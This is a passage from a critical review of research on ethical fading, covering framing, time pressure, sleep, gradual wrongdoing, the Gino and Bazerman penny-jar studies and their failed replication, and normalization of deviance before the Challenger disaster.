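Tenbrunsel used the 94% and 44% figures to interpret the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers recommended postponing the launch, but managers at the contractor were asked to make a "management decision" and chose to go ahead. She argues that this phrase helped them lose sight of the ethical question, which was about saving lives. It may have, but the managers had just heard their engineers' warning, and we can't test whether a different phrase would have changed their decision.

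Systems for punishing ethical violations are common, so it matters whether penalties generally hide the ethical side of a choice. In a survey cited by Chui and Grieder (2019), 54% of employees worldwide said their organization had a system for investigating and disciplining ethical violations. *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) suggests that the effect depends largely on the penalty. Sooy gave 480 experienced participants either an adapted version of the pollution case or a case about disclosing bad news to investors. He was interested in the US securities regulator, which from 2012 to 2014 settled about 90% of its enforcement actions without requiring anyone to admit fault.

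Among managers who would be penalized personally, those who would also have to admit fault more often saw compliance as an ethical choice and complied more. Penalties on the firm also made managers more likely to see an ethical choice, with or without an admission of fault. Every version had some penalty, so Sooy did not retest the comparison between a weak fine and none. But his results count against the idea that any penalty turns an ethical choice into a business one. A fine that comes with blame may remind people that they would be doing something wrong.

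### The name of the game

A label can change behavior even when the money stays the same. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others. Among American students, roughly a third cooperated under the first name and two-thirds under the second. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate, and people who predicted the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name. An experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors gave similar results.

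Weber and colleagues describe a related 1999 experiment by Batson and Moran. Players cooperated more when the researchers presented the game as a study of social exchange than when they presented it as a study of business transactions. The difference disappeared among players who had been led to feel strong empathy for the other person, which suggests that people can still consider someone else's interests under a business label.

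Later work casts doubt on the idea that such labels hide ethics. In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues again found more cooperation in a "Community Game", this time compared with a "Stock Market Game". But the difference vanished when only one of the two players had a choice, or when the players took turns. The label therefore seems to have changed what players expected of each other. Someone who expects a "Wall Street" opponent to be ruthless may refuse to cooperate out of self-protection, while still seeing that cooperating would be the decent thing to do.

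An experiment can avoid this problem by giving the other person no decision to make. In the first study of *It's Just Business*, Rees and colleagues asked 219 online participants to divide an imaginary $87 with a recipient who had to accept any offer. The recipient knew only that the sum was between $5 and $90, so participants could understate it. Before dividing the money, most participants watched one of three one-minute commercials from the same company. One showed a large office screen, another showed a woman using technology to help children communicate, and the third showed people using smartphones in social settings.

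| Shown before the game | Average misreporting of the $87 |
|---|---|
| Business commercial | $15.25 |
| Ethics-related commercial | $5.76 |
| General commercial | $19.25 |
| No commercial | $16.09 |

People misreported significantly more after the business commercial than after the ethics-related one (p = .03), and Rees and colleagues conclude that a business frame leads to more misrepresentation than an ethical one. But people who saw the business commercial misreported no more than people who saw no commercial. People may treat dividing money as business unless something suggests otherwise. Alternatively, the ethics-related commercial, which was about helping children, may have put viewers in a kinder mood or reminded them of ethics. In that case the experiment shows that such cues reduce lying, but provides little evidence about whether a business frame hides ethics. In a second study,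 students first described a picture of a stack of money, the Ten Commandments or a fish, and the difference in misreporting between the business and ethical groups was only marginal. Both studies used imaginary money, so no one lost anything when participants lied.

### Before, during and after

People often expect to act ethically and then don't. In a 2019 paper on negotiation, Rees and colleagues describe a model that attributes this to a conflict between a "should self", concerned with principles, and a "want self", concerned with what is practical and rewarding at the moment. When a negotiator imagines next week's meeting, the should self dominates, and she expects to be honest. During the meeting the want self takes over, and she becomes less aware of the ethical side of a useful lie. Afterwards the should self returns, and she remembers having been more honest than she was, so she has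 no reason to prepare differently next time.

The standard illustration is a 2001 study by Woodzicka and LaFrance, which University of Notre Dame's *We're not as ethical as we think we are* summarizes. Participants imagined a job interview in which a man asks a young woman questions such as whether people find her desirable. Of the participants, 68% said they would refuse to answer and 28% said they would do something more drastic, such as walking out. In real interviews, nobody refused. About half ignored the harassment and answered, and 26% politely asked the interviewer why he wanted to know.

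The study clearly shows that people mispredict what they will do. It is poor evidence of ethical fading, however, because a woman who needs the job can answer a question while fully aware that it is improper. In such cases, the want self may prevail even though she sees the ethical issue. She is also the target of the misconduct.

Pacific Standard's *Memories of Unethical Behavior Fade Over Time* describes separate research on the memory phase. In nine studies with more than 2,000 participants, Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino found that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear and vivid. Harvard has since found that Gino committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies, so other researchers need to confirm this result. An experiment from 1958 suggests that people may also adjust their standards. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes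 how Mills asked schoolchildren for their views on cheating and then gave them a chance to cheat. Those who cheated became more lenient about it.

### Fading, bounded ethicality and ethical blindness

Bounded ethicality, a term that often appears beside fading, was introduced by Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji in 2005. It covers all the systematic ways in which people act against their own values without being aware of it, including fading. Rees and colleagues cite research in which people divided scarce resources, and most took more than others thought they deserved without realizing it. Fading may not explain this, because these people may have seen the ethical side of the choice and thought hard about fairness, but had too generous an idea of their own fair share.

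Palazzo and colleagues define ethical blindness as a temporary inability to see the ethical dimension of a decision. An ethically blind person departs from values he really holds, is unaware of this at the time, and returns to those values when the situation changes. A swindler who has never cared about honesty is therefore not ethically blind, even if he gives no thought to his victims.

Palazzo and colleagues argue that ethical blindness is most likely when a person's habitual frame, the pressures at work and the beliefs of the wider society all reinforce one another, and less likely when those pressures contradict the frame. Their example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, where people trained to think about profit were rewarded for deals at a time when free-market ideas dominated. They add that an ethical frame can also be dangerous if a person cannot see a situation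 in any other way, and cite killings in the name of religion.

It is hard to confirm that anyone has met this definition. Palazzo and colleagues quote a German policeman who took part in mass killings in the early 1940s. He said it occurred to him only years later that this had not been right, but someone who had known all along might well say the same.

### Other people's misconduct

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue in *Stumbling into bad behavior*, a 2011 newspaper article, that fading also affects how people see wrongdoing by others. According to Cooley's *Ethical Fading*, a summary of the article, they apply this argument to corporate boards, auditing firms and credit-rating agencies. Psychologists use the term motivated blindness for cases where people miss misconduct because it is in their interest to miss it. For instance, an auditor whose firm depends on a client's fees has a reason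 not to look closely at that client's accounts.

Rees and colleagues illustrate the problem with an investment exercise that Zhang, Fletcher, Gino and Bazerman published in 2015. Participants advise a long-term investor who can accept moderate risk. They see several years of returns for four funds and recommend one. Most choose the Fortitude fund, which has grown strongly with almost no ups and downs. Its returns match those that one of Bernard Madoff's largest investors saw before Madoff's fraud collapsed. No honest fund could beat the market so steadily for so long, but according to Rees and colleagues, this impossibility fades from people's minds.

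The exercise shows that many people fail to recognize a sign of fraud, but it is less clear that this has anything to do with ethics or motives. Someone who does not know how much honest returns vary will think the fund is excellent, and a conscientious adviser who thought so would recommend it. To show motivated blindness, researchers would need to pay some advisers a commission on Fortitude and others a flat fee, then compare how many in each group raise doubts.

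The people around Madoff are better examples of a motive at work, but they did notice something. Rees and colleagues quote a trader who says that he and others knew the steady gains were statistically impossible. They wondered how Madoff did it, and then, he says, "You'd stop yourself from wondering." Moore discusses David Kugel, a longtime Madoff trader who avoided asking where the returns came from, which she calls willful ignorance. She cites a 2005 study in which shoppers asked for less information about how ethical an attractive product was if the answer mattered to them. People who avoid a question usually suspect the answer, so these cases fall between seeing an ethical problem and not seeing it.

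### Failing to notice or finding an excuse

Moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for justifying a wrong act to oneself, is a rival explanation for much of this evidence. One of Moore's MBA students wrote in an essay that he would never steal, and in the next paragraph that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. When she pointed out the contradiction, he replied that this was not theft, because he wouldn't steal. He said he was getting back at a greedy company and that the loss to it was tiny. He had his answers ready, so he had clearly noticed that someone might object.

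The same explanation fits the pollution experiment. A manager who faces a small fine may see that breaking the agreement is wrong, and then decide to pay the fine if anyone catches him. He would call the choice a business decision and cheat more often, as the fading account predicts. The effect of large incentives is equally hard to interpret. In a 1998 experiment, Tenbrunsel found that negotiators misrepresented more when they could win $100 than when they could win $1. Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize narrowed people's attention to themselves, but someone who saw clearly that they were lying and wanted the $100 would have behaved the same way. They offer a similar explanation for the finding that people lie more when they face a loss under time pressure.

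Some experiments show that excuses themselves make a difference. Moore describes one from 2011 in which Shalvi and colleagues paid people a dollar for each point they reported rolling on a die. Only the first roll counted, but some people rolled again. Those who did lied more than people who rolled once, particularly if one of the extra rolls was high. An extra six gives no new right to the money, so it helps only someone who feels that inventing a number would be wrong and that reporting a six they actually rolled is not quite as bad. At least some of the liars must therefore have noticed an ethical issue.

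To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure what people notice before they choose, and then vary reminders and excuses separately. In the pollution case, they could first ask participants, without mentioning ethics, to write down what matters in the decision. They could then remind some participants who breathes the gases, and tell others that the fine goes to the government and pays for no cleanup, which would remove the excuse that a fine makes up for the harm.

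| What researchers do | If cheaters fail to notice | If cheaters notice and excuse themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an open list of what matters | Cheaters leave out the people harmed | Cheaters mention them |
| Add a reminder of who is harmed | Cheating falls | Cheating changes little |
| Remove an excuse | Cheating changes little | Cheating falls |

Writing the list could make people think harder, so another group should choose without writing one. The reminder is also an imperfect test, because it may make people care more about a harm they had already seen, so the list is needed as well. If cheaters left the victims off the list and a reminder then stopped them from cheating, both results would be hard to explain with the excuse theory.

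Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Butterfield and his colleagues collected open lists but did not measure cheating. In the 1999 experiments, Tenbrunsel and Messick varied the fine and had people classify the decision. Rees and colleagues varied the frame but asked about people's thoughts only after they had divided the money, when those who had lied might have wanted to make themselves look better. Shalvi and colleagues varied the excuse but did not measure what people noticed. None of these studies combined an open measure of noticing with both reminders and excuses, so it is still unclear which of the two theories is right.

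The answer may also change as a person repeats the same act. Palazzo and colleagues suggest that people often sense at first that something is wrong, but their unease weakens until they no longer see the issue. Moore's student needed his arguments about greedy corporations when his teacher challenged him. After a year of picking up the paper at the same counter every morning, he may no longer think of them. If an experiment has people choose only once, researchers could observe him making the excuse but not the later change, when he stops needing it.

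## Time pressure, mental load and time to think

People in a hurry may behave worse than usual because they don't have time to notice an ethical issue, or better because they don't have time to think of an excuse for doing the wrong thing. Psychologists have tested these possibilities by rushing people, distracting them or depriving them of sleep, but only a few of their experiments recorded what people noticed, rather than just what they did.

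### Seminary students in a hurry

The best-known experiment was based on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record it. He told some they were late and should hurry, some to go right over, and others they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

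| Hurry | Students | Offered some help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Medium | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

This apparently large effect depends on very few people. An exact test comparing the ten most hurried students with the other 30 gives a p-value of about .03. If one more of the ten had helped, the p-value would have been about .15.

People often retell the study for its irony, since some students stepped over the man on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan. Of the students speaking on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of the parable. It had groups of 19 and 21 students, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 60 per group.

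Darley and Batson doubted that all the hurried students had seen someone in need and chosen to leave him. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned the man as possibly needing help. But some said they had not realised this as they passed, and so had not seen the scene as "an occasion for an ethical decision". Others arrived anxious and upset, and seem to have decided not to stop. They had a respectable reason, because someone was waiting for them next door, and may have judged that keeping the appointment came first. In Rest's terms, only the first group failed in sensitivity, because the second had noticed the issue.

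The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many students were in each group. The man in the doorway, who did not know which students were in a hurry, rated each student from 0 to 5. A 0 meant the student had not noticed that the man might need help, a 1 meant the student had noticed but offered no help, and a higher score meant the student had helped in some way. When a 0 was hard to tell from a 1, the researchers relied on a questionnaire that students filled in later.

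Of the ten most hurried students, one helped, three to five noticed the man's need and walked on, and four to six did not notice it. These ranges follow from the group's average score of 0.7, which means the ten scores add up to 7. The student who helped scored 2 to 4 (the separate averages for the two talks rule out a 5). That leaves 3 to 5 points for the other nine, who each scored 1 if they noticed the need and 0 if they did not.

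Even so, the experiment doesn't show that hurry made students notice less. Up to three of the eight students with time to spare may also not have noticed that the man needed help. The scores depend partly on what students said afterwards, and those who walked past him had a motive to say they hadn't realized.

### A loss, a deadline and a stereo

Time pressure might also make people more easily swayed by how someone describes a choice. Kern and Chugh (2009), in *Bounded Ethicality*, tested this by describing the same odds as either a gain or a loss. They told some participants that they had a 25% chance of gaining a deal and others that they had a 75% chance of losing it. People will usually do more to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain, so Kern and Chugh expected participants to lie more when the odds were described as a loss.

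In one experiment, 46 pairs of MBA students negotiated the sale of a family property. The sellers wanted it put to a tasteful use, but the buyer's agents secretly represented a developer of high-rise hotels. About 65% of agents who had read about losing the deal lied about the plans, compared with 33% of those who had read about gaining it. All the pairs had 45 minutes, so the experiment did not test whether time pressure mattered.

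Kern and Chugh varied time pressure only in an imaginary sale. They asked 93 people to imagine selling a stereo before a trip abroad. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to falsely say yes when a buyer asked whether they had any other offers. Kern and Chugh told some participants to answer quickly and go with their first instinct, and others to think carefully. Those answering quickly averaged 5.46 with the loss wording and 3.88 with the gain wording. Among those told to think carefully, the wording made no significant difference.

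Kern and Chugh's participants were not negotiating, and the study did not measure whether they had lost sight of the ethical issue. Rees and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a finding about negotiators and suggest that ethical fading explains it. The evidence that time pressure changed the effect of the wording is also weak, since the test statistic was 3.97 and the threshold for statistical significance was about 3.95.

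Time pressure also did not make people more willing to lie overall. If the four groups were about equal in size, the average was roughly 4.7 with time pressure and 4.6 without it. The effect of losses may not be general. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022) found that people lied no more when facing losses than when facing gains.

### Rolling a die against the clock

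Psychologists also disagree about whether a person's first impulse is to lie or to tell the truth. Time pressure should increase lying if people lie on impulse and need self-control to be honest, but reduce it if the truth comes to mind first and a lie takes effort to invent.

In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had students roll a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that only the person rolling could see the result. Students earned ten shekels, about $2.50, for each point they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a clearly higher group average shows that some students lied.

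Each of the two experiments had 72 students after a few exclusions. In one, students rolled three times and reported the first roll, with either a 20-second limit or no limit. In the other, they rolled once, and the limit was eight seconds.

| Task | Average report with a time limit | Average report without one |
|---|---|---|
| Three rolls, report the first | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| One roll | 4.38 | 3.42 |

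Students reported higher numbers under time pressure in both experiments. Without a time limit, the researchers still found evidence of lying among students who rolled three times, but none among those who rolled once. As in the 2011 die experiment, seeing a higher number on a later roll may have given students an excuse to report it. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people lie automatically when it pays, and refrain only if they have time to think and no excuse.

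In the one-roll experiment, students under time pressure who reported higher numbers felt worse afterwards (a correlation of .48). Students who had honestly rolled a high number had no obvious reason to feel bad, so some of the liars may have felt that they had done wrong. But the researchers measured mood only after the report, and they found no such link in the three-roll experiment.

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) soon challenged the conclusion in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*. They used an eight-sided die and had each person report many rolls. Shalvi and colleagues replied in *Honesty requires time* that these changes made the studies hard to compare. They also argued that the new data supported the original conclusion, because lying had appeared only at the start of the experiment.

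In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) ran a closer test. They publicly registered their plans, then repeated the one-roll experiment twice. In the first attempt, with 428 participants, the correlation between time pressure and cheating was .05, whereas the difference between conditions in the original experiment corresponds to a correlation of about .27. They had tested people in much larger groups than the original researchers did, so they ran the second attempt in small groups. With 297 participants, the correlation was .03.

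Neither result was significant. The data from the two attempts were about 16 and 10 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one. Both attempts used samples at least four times as large as the original, so they are much better evidence, and they suggest that time pressure has little or no effect on this task.

The task is also poorly suited to studying noticing. Shalvi and colleagues found that 25 of 26 other students could remember their rolls under the same time limits. A student who rolls a two and reports a six therefore almost certainly knows the report is false, even if he gives no thought to whether it is wrong.

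### Who loses when someone lies

Lying about a die roll usually costs only the researchers, whom participants may hardly think of as victims. Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, suggested that this explains why the results conflict. They pooled 73 experiments with 12,711 participants in which researchers pushed some people to rely on intuition. In 57 of these, lying hurt only something abstract, such as a research budget, and in the other 16 it hurt a specific person, such as another participant.

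When the victim was abstract, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 40 in 100 people would ordinarily lie, about 49 would do so when relying on intuition. Intuition had no clear effect when the victim was concrete. Köbis and colleagues think that people have a selfish impulse to lie and an impulse not to harm others, and that the two cancel out when the harm falls on a particular person.

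The difference between the two kinds of victim just missed statistical significance (p = .052). Only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure, but these included the four most precise experiments with a concrete victim, which Valerio Capraro ran alone or with colleagues. In each of the four, one player could send another a true or false message, and the results all pointed toward fewer lies under time pressure.

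Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the theory directly in a preregistered experiment with 764 participants in China. Participants rolled three dice on their phones and reported the first result for money. Some believed that reporting a higher number would leave less for another player, while others believed they were playing alone. The program recorded the real rolls, so the researchers could see which participants cheated.

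| Who loses | Cheated with a 13-second limit | Cheated without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another player | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| No other player | 23.0% | 20.4% |

Time pressure had no significant effect on cheating with either kind of victim. People cheated more when another player would lose, the opposite of what one might expect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen sharing a prize as a contest they were supposed to win.

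The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it has weaknesses. The other player did not exist, and some participants may have suspected this or guessed that the phone was recording their rolls. The time limit was also mild. On a five-point scale of how much time pressure affected them, participants with a limit averaged 2.65 and those without one 2.39.

None of this research shows whether a concrete victim makes people notice an ethical issue, as Jones's idea of closeness would predict. Failing to notice can make people look more honest, because they may overlook a chance to cheat. For example, someone may return the right change only because it never occurs to him to keep the extra money. In 2018, Lohse, Simon and Konrad reported more honesty under time pressure, and the title of their paper gives two possible explanations, "conscious decision or a problem of awareness".

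### Tired and distracted people

Research on sleep has measured recognition more directly. In one of the studies in *Sleep and moral awareness* (Barnes, Gunia and Wagner, 2015), 90 participants judged how far a scenario involved a moral issue. One group had slept for just under seven hours and the other for about four and a half, according to a magazine report, MiNDFOOD's *Sleep deprivation makes us immoral*. The group that had slept less scored lower on moral awareness.

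The question was itself a cue, so the result doesn't show what tired people notice unprompted.

Barnes and colleagues also looked at six years of Google searches. Searches for moral topics fell on the Monday after the clocks went forward in spring, when many people have lost sleep, but searches for other topics did not. Using search data avoids the artificial setting of a laboratory, but the data cover only six such Mondays. People who search less for moral topics may also still notice ethical issues at work just as quickly.

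Other sleep studies concern later steps in Rest's model. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine describes a 2007 study in which 26 healthy adults judged moral dilemmas when rested and again after 53 hours awake. The researchers concluded that sleep loss makes it harder to combine emotion and reasoning in moral judgments. Like Kohlberg's dilemmas, the ones in this study test how people judge a moral issue, not whether they notice it.

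Findings about sleep loss and cheating are mixed. A 2011 paper by Barnes and three colleagues linked lack of sleep to unethical behavior in the laboratory and at work, but in 2023 Ling, Loh and Kurniawan found no increase in cheating for money after 24 hours without sleep. Time of day may affect people differently. In *Virtuous Rhythms*, Herbert describes research in which early risers cheated more in the evening and night owls more in the morning. None of these results shows whether the people who cheated noticed that it was wrong.

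Studies of mental load, which means keeping the mind busy with another task, have the same limitation. Reis and colleagues had people remember strings of letters while they reported private die rolls for money. In two of three experiments, people lied less when they had more letters to remember. This may be because lying takes effort, or because people with a lot to remember are less likely to think of lying. The experiments don't establish which is right, and neither explanation would mean that people with a busy mind are more alert to ethics.

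Another line of research is based on the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used it on one task have less left to resist cheating on the next. Psychologists call this ego depletion. Köbis and colleagues pooled 73 experiments, 30 of which used ego depletion, more than any other method. Cheng and colleagues note that the effects of such tasks are often close to zero, and cite a large preregistered test across several sites. If these tasks barely affect self-control, the experiments that used them provide little evidence about how people respond to temptation when mentally tired. They provide even less evidence about moral awareness, because they measured lying.

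### What people do with extra time

Extra time should help most when an ethical issue takes some working out, as with the rounding rule Maya approved at the phone company. If she has two minutes for the list of 30 changes, she can spend four seconds on each, but in an hour she could check the rule against the contract or add up the cost to customers.

But suppose she notices the problem in the first minute and will get a bonus if the update goes out today. She could spend the rest of the hour finding out that rival companies round up too, that few customers ever complain, and that the lawyers have not objected. If she then approves the update, the extra time has made it easier to do what she already wanted.

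An experiment by Daniel Batson and his colleagues, published in 1997, shows how people can use a fair procedure in this way. Participants decided whether they or someone else would do an unpleasant task, and could toss a coin to settle it. About 85% of those who said they had used the coin escaped the task, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a fair toss. They evidently knew that fairness mattered, or at least that they should appear fair, because otherwise they had no reason to use the coin.

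Mental load may make it harder for people to excuse their own wrongdoing. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) found less moral hypocrisy, the habit of judging one's own wrongdoing more gently than other people's, when participants had to keep their minds busy. The proposed explanation is that excusing oneself takes more thought than condemning someone else. This would also explain why a person might be less honest after a night to think than when in a hurry.

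Some evidence favors taking more time. In a 2012 experiment by Gunia and colleagues, people who had time to think lied less, even though the lie would have hurt a particular person. Cheng and colleagues found that participants with a strong moral identity cheated more with a time limit than without one, which could mean that they needed time to act on their values. But this was one of ten interactions in an exploratory analysis and was barely significant (p = .046), so it could easily be due to chance.

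Telling people to think longer may not be enough. In a separate study, Kern and Chugh gave 162 people a case about hiring a consultant to get inside information about a competitor. Those told to take their time spent about 41 seconds on it, and those told to be quick spent 32, but the slower group was no less willing to hire the consultant. The researchers did not ask what the slower group thought about in the extra nine seconds, which could have been the ethics of the plan or its chances of success.

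## Whether gradual wrongdoing escapes notice

Misconduct may be harder to notice when it grows slowly. Suppose Maya's phone company moves from billing by the second to billing by the minute over two years. It first rounds calls up to the next 15 seconds, a year later to the next 30 seconds, and a year after that to the full minute. The average customer pays an extra 10 cents a month, then 20, then 40. If Maya compares each new rule with the previous one, she sees three small adjustments.

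People use "slippery slope" for two separate claims about cases like this. One is that observers such as Maya miss misconduct that grows in small steps. The other is that wrongdoers progress from small misdeeds to large ones they would have refused at the start. Either can be true without the other. For example, Maya could miss all three changes even if the executives had planned the full minute from the beginning.

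### Pennies in a jar

The best-known evidence about observers comes from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In its first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies that always held about $10. They could approve or reject an estimate of the amount shown under each photograph. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They knew the estimate might come from another participant, who earned more if a higher estimate was approved.

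The researchers had set the estimates themselves. For half of the participants, the figure stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, it rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw the same estimates of about $14 for the last six rounds. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for people who had seen the jump.

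Gino and Bazerman modeled the payments on the incentives of an auditor, who gains by pleasing a client but risks a penalty. An approver earned 4% of each estimate she approved and nothing for a rejection. The computer had a 10% chance of checking her decision, and if it did, it fined her $5 for approving an estimate that was more than 10% off. The expected fine for approving a bad estimate was therefore 50 cents. Approving a bad estimate of $14 earned 56 cents, so she gained 6 cents on average. Approving one of $11.20 earned about 45 cents, so she lost 5 cents on average. The break-even point was $12.50.

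An approver who knew how much was in the jar and cared only about money would have approved the first three estimates in the gradual series, which were accurate enough, rejected the next four, and approved everything from round 8 on. She would also have approved every $14 estimate after a sudden jump, so the payments cannot explain why one group approved twice as often as the other. Approvers who rejected $14 estimates gave up a few cents a round, either out of honesty or because they disliked the risk of losing $5.

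Three more studies showed the same pattern. In the second, people approved estimates for only two rounds after the figure reached $14. The third paid some participants a flat fee, and the fourth paid $1 for each correct decision.

| Study | People | What approvers earned | Approved $14 after a gradual rise | Approved $14 after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for approving | 52% | 24% |
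| 2 | 74 | More for approving | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | More for approving | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 per correct decision | 19% | 3% |

### A missed lie or a misjudged jar

Even if these figures are sound, they may have little to do with ethics. In the last four rounds of the second study, participants guessed the amount themselves and earned money if they came within 10% of it. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. After twelve rounds in which the estimates climbed from $10 to $14, the gradual group had apparently come to believe that the jar held more money.

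To approve $14 honestly, a person had to believe that the jar held at least $12.73. If the guesses followed a bell curve, about 16% of people in the gradual group guessed at least that much, compared with fewer than 1% in the other group. Those figures are close to the approval rates in the fourth study, where people had every reason to be accurate and $14 was approved by 19% of the gradual group and 3% of the other. Most of the people who approved $14 in that study may simply have misjudged how much the jar held.

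The third study came closer to measuring whether participants were thinking about ethics. After the approvals, they completed 12 word fragments such as "F R _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "fruit". People who had seen the jump produced an average of 1.34 words related to unethical behavior, compared with 0.96 for people who had seen the gradual rise. This is a good way to avoid cueing, because nobody asked about ethics. The jump group also took longer over each decision (7.4 seconds, against 5.6), which Gino and Bazerman take as a sign that people approved the gradual increases more automatically. But most people would pause at a figure that suddenly rose by $4, whether or not they suspected a lie.

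One result from the first study is hard to explain by a failure to notice. The gradual group approved 26% of the estimates in round 11 and 61% in round 12, although the estimates were about $14 in both rounds. Round 12 was the first in which the estimate had stopped rising. If that is why approvals went up, participants must have noticed the earlier increases.

### What became of the result

In February 2025 Bazerman posted a note about the paper on the website of Many Co-Authors, a project in which people who published with Gino report on their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study", and it did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. FORRT's register of replications for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* also lists one attempt, which failed.

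Bazerman's note does not name the failed replication or give its numbers, and how much the failure proves depends on those numbers. In the first study, the two groups differed by about 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. A replication with the same sample size, 76 people, would have detected an effect that large about 96% of the time. Detecting an effect half as large 80% of the time would take about 170 people, so a small replication could have missed it.

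No dependable experiment currently supports the claim about observers, therefore, but it is still plausible. Research on vision has found that people often miss gradual changes to a picture in front of them, and Gino and Bazerman based their prediction partly on that work. But an observer of misconduct can often compare each change with more than the step before it. Maya has the contract, which promises billing by the second, and even the first change, to 15 seconds, breaks it.

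### From small lies to large ones

Research on wrongdoers is independent of the jar studies. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* defines the slippery slope as the tendency of people who have acted unethically to repeat and escalate the behavior. It adds that misconduct weakens the wrongdoer's moral sensitivity. If so, people's own earlier acts could make them ethically blind.

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), by Neil Garrett, Dan Ariely and two colleagues, provides the most direct evidence for this. Participants saw a jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a poorer view of it, on how much it held. When exaggerating benefited the participants, they exaggerated more as the session went on, although the payments gave them no added reason to lie. Among those who did the task in a brain scanner, the response to lying in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened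 with repetition. A larger drop predicted a larger increase in the next lie.

This resembles Gioia's account of his early months at Ford, when he stopped waking at night over the recall files. But the amygdala responds to many things, including novelty. Even if the weaker response means people felt calmer about lying, they may still have known their advice was dishonest.

Unlike Garrett and his colleagues, David Welsh and three colleagues compared gradual with sudden temptation in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). Some participants had chances to cheat that grew over several rounds, while others abruptly faced a large one. In four studies, people cheated more when the change was gradual. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, since each small misdeed made the next easier to justify. Encouraging people to focus on avoiding bad outcomes reduced the effect.

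On this explanation, wrongdoers do notice the ethical issue, at least at first, because people don't need to excuse an act that seems innocent to them. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* fits this explanation. In two studies with imagined situations, people who justified a misdeed became more inclined to behave unethically again, especially if being moral mattered little to their self-image. Participants in those studies had not chosen the first misdeed, so a third study looked at real behavior.

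Other experiments found that severe wrongdoing was less likely when people approached it gradually. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and three colleagues had participants compete for a contract in a game where they could bribe the official who awarded it. In four studies, people were more likely to offer a severe bribe when they could do so at once than when they had first offered a smaller one. The payoff was the same either way, so a larger reward does not explain the difference.

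The two sets of results may conflict because the first steps were different. People can treat overstating a score for a little money as trivial, but offering an official a small favor is already bribery, which may make it obvious that a larger favor would be too. It may also be easier to excuse one serious act as an exception than a series of them. No study has tested these explanations against each other, and an experiment would have to use the same kind of misconduct for both.

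Cheating can also increase over time without earlier cheating causing it, as when someone cheats only in the final round. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses the slippery slope alongside the cheat-at-the-end effect, in which people are more dishonest at their last opportunity.

Observers seem to believe that wrongdoing escalates. In four studies, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, in *On the Highway to Hell*, found that people expected someone who had committed an immoral act to behave worse in the future than in the past. The studies measured expectations, which may be wrong, but they suggest that people who notice a first offense will watch for a second.

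In a memoir quoted in *Inside an Academic Scandal* (Bazerman, 2025), the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel describes how he came to invent data. He began by reporting only the measures that had worked and looking for reasons to drop inconvenient participants, which many of his colleagues also did. Then, alone in his office, he "changed an unexpected 2 into a 4". Later he made up whole experiments at home in the evening.

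Stapel checked that the door was closed before running the altered numbers, so he evidently knew he was doing something he had to hide. He writes that in the later years there was "no thought process involved any more", which is closer to ethical blindness. But the memoir is weak evidence, because Stapel is an admitted fabricator with a reason to describe his fraud as something that crept up on him, and people close to the case told Bazerman that it began earlier than he says.

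### Normalization of deviance

Standards can also slip gradually in organizations. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage, decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When they found erosion on later flights, they could point to the earlier decision. They gradually accepted more damage and came to see it as an expected part of flying. In January 1986, a joint failed and all seven astronauts on Challenger died.

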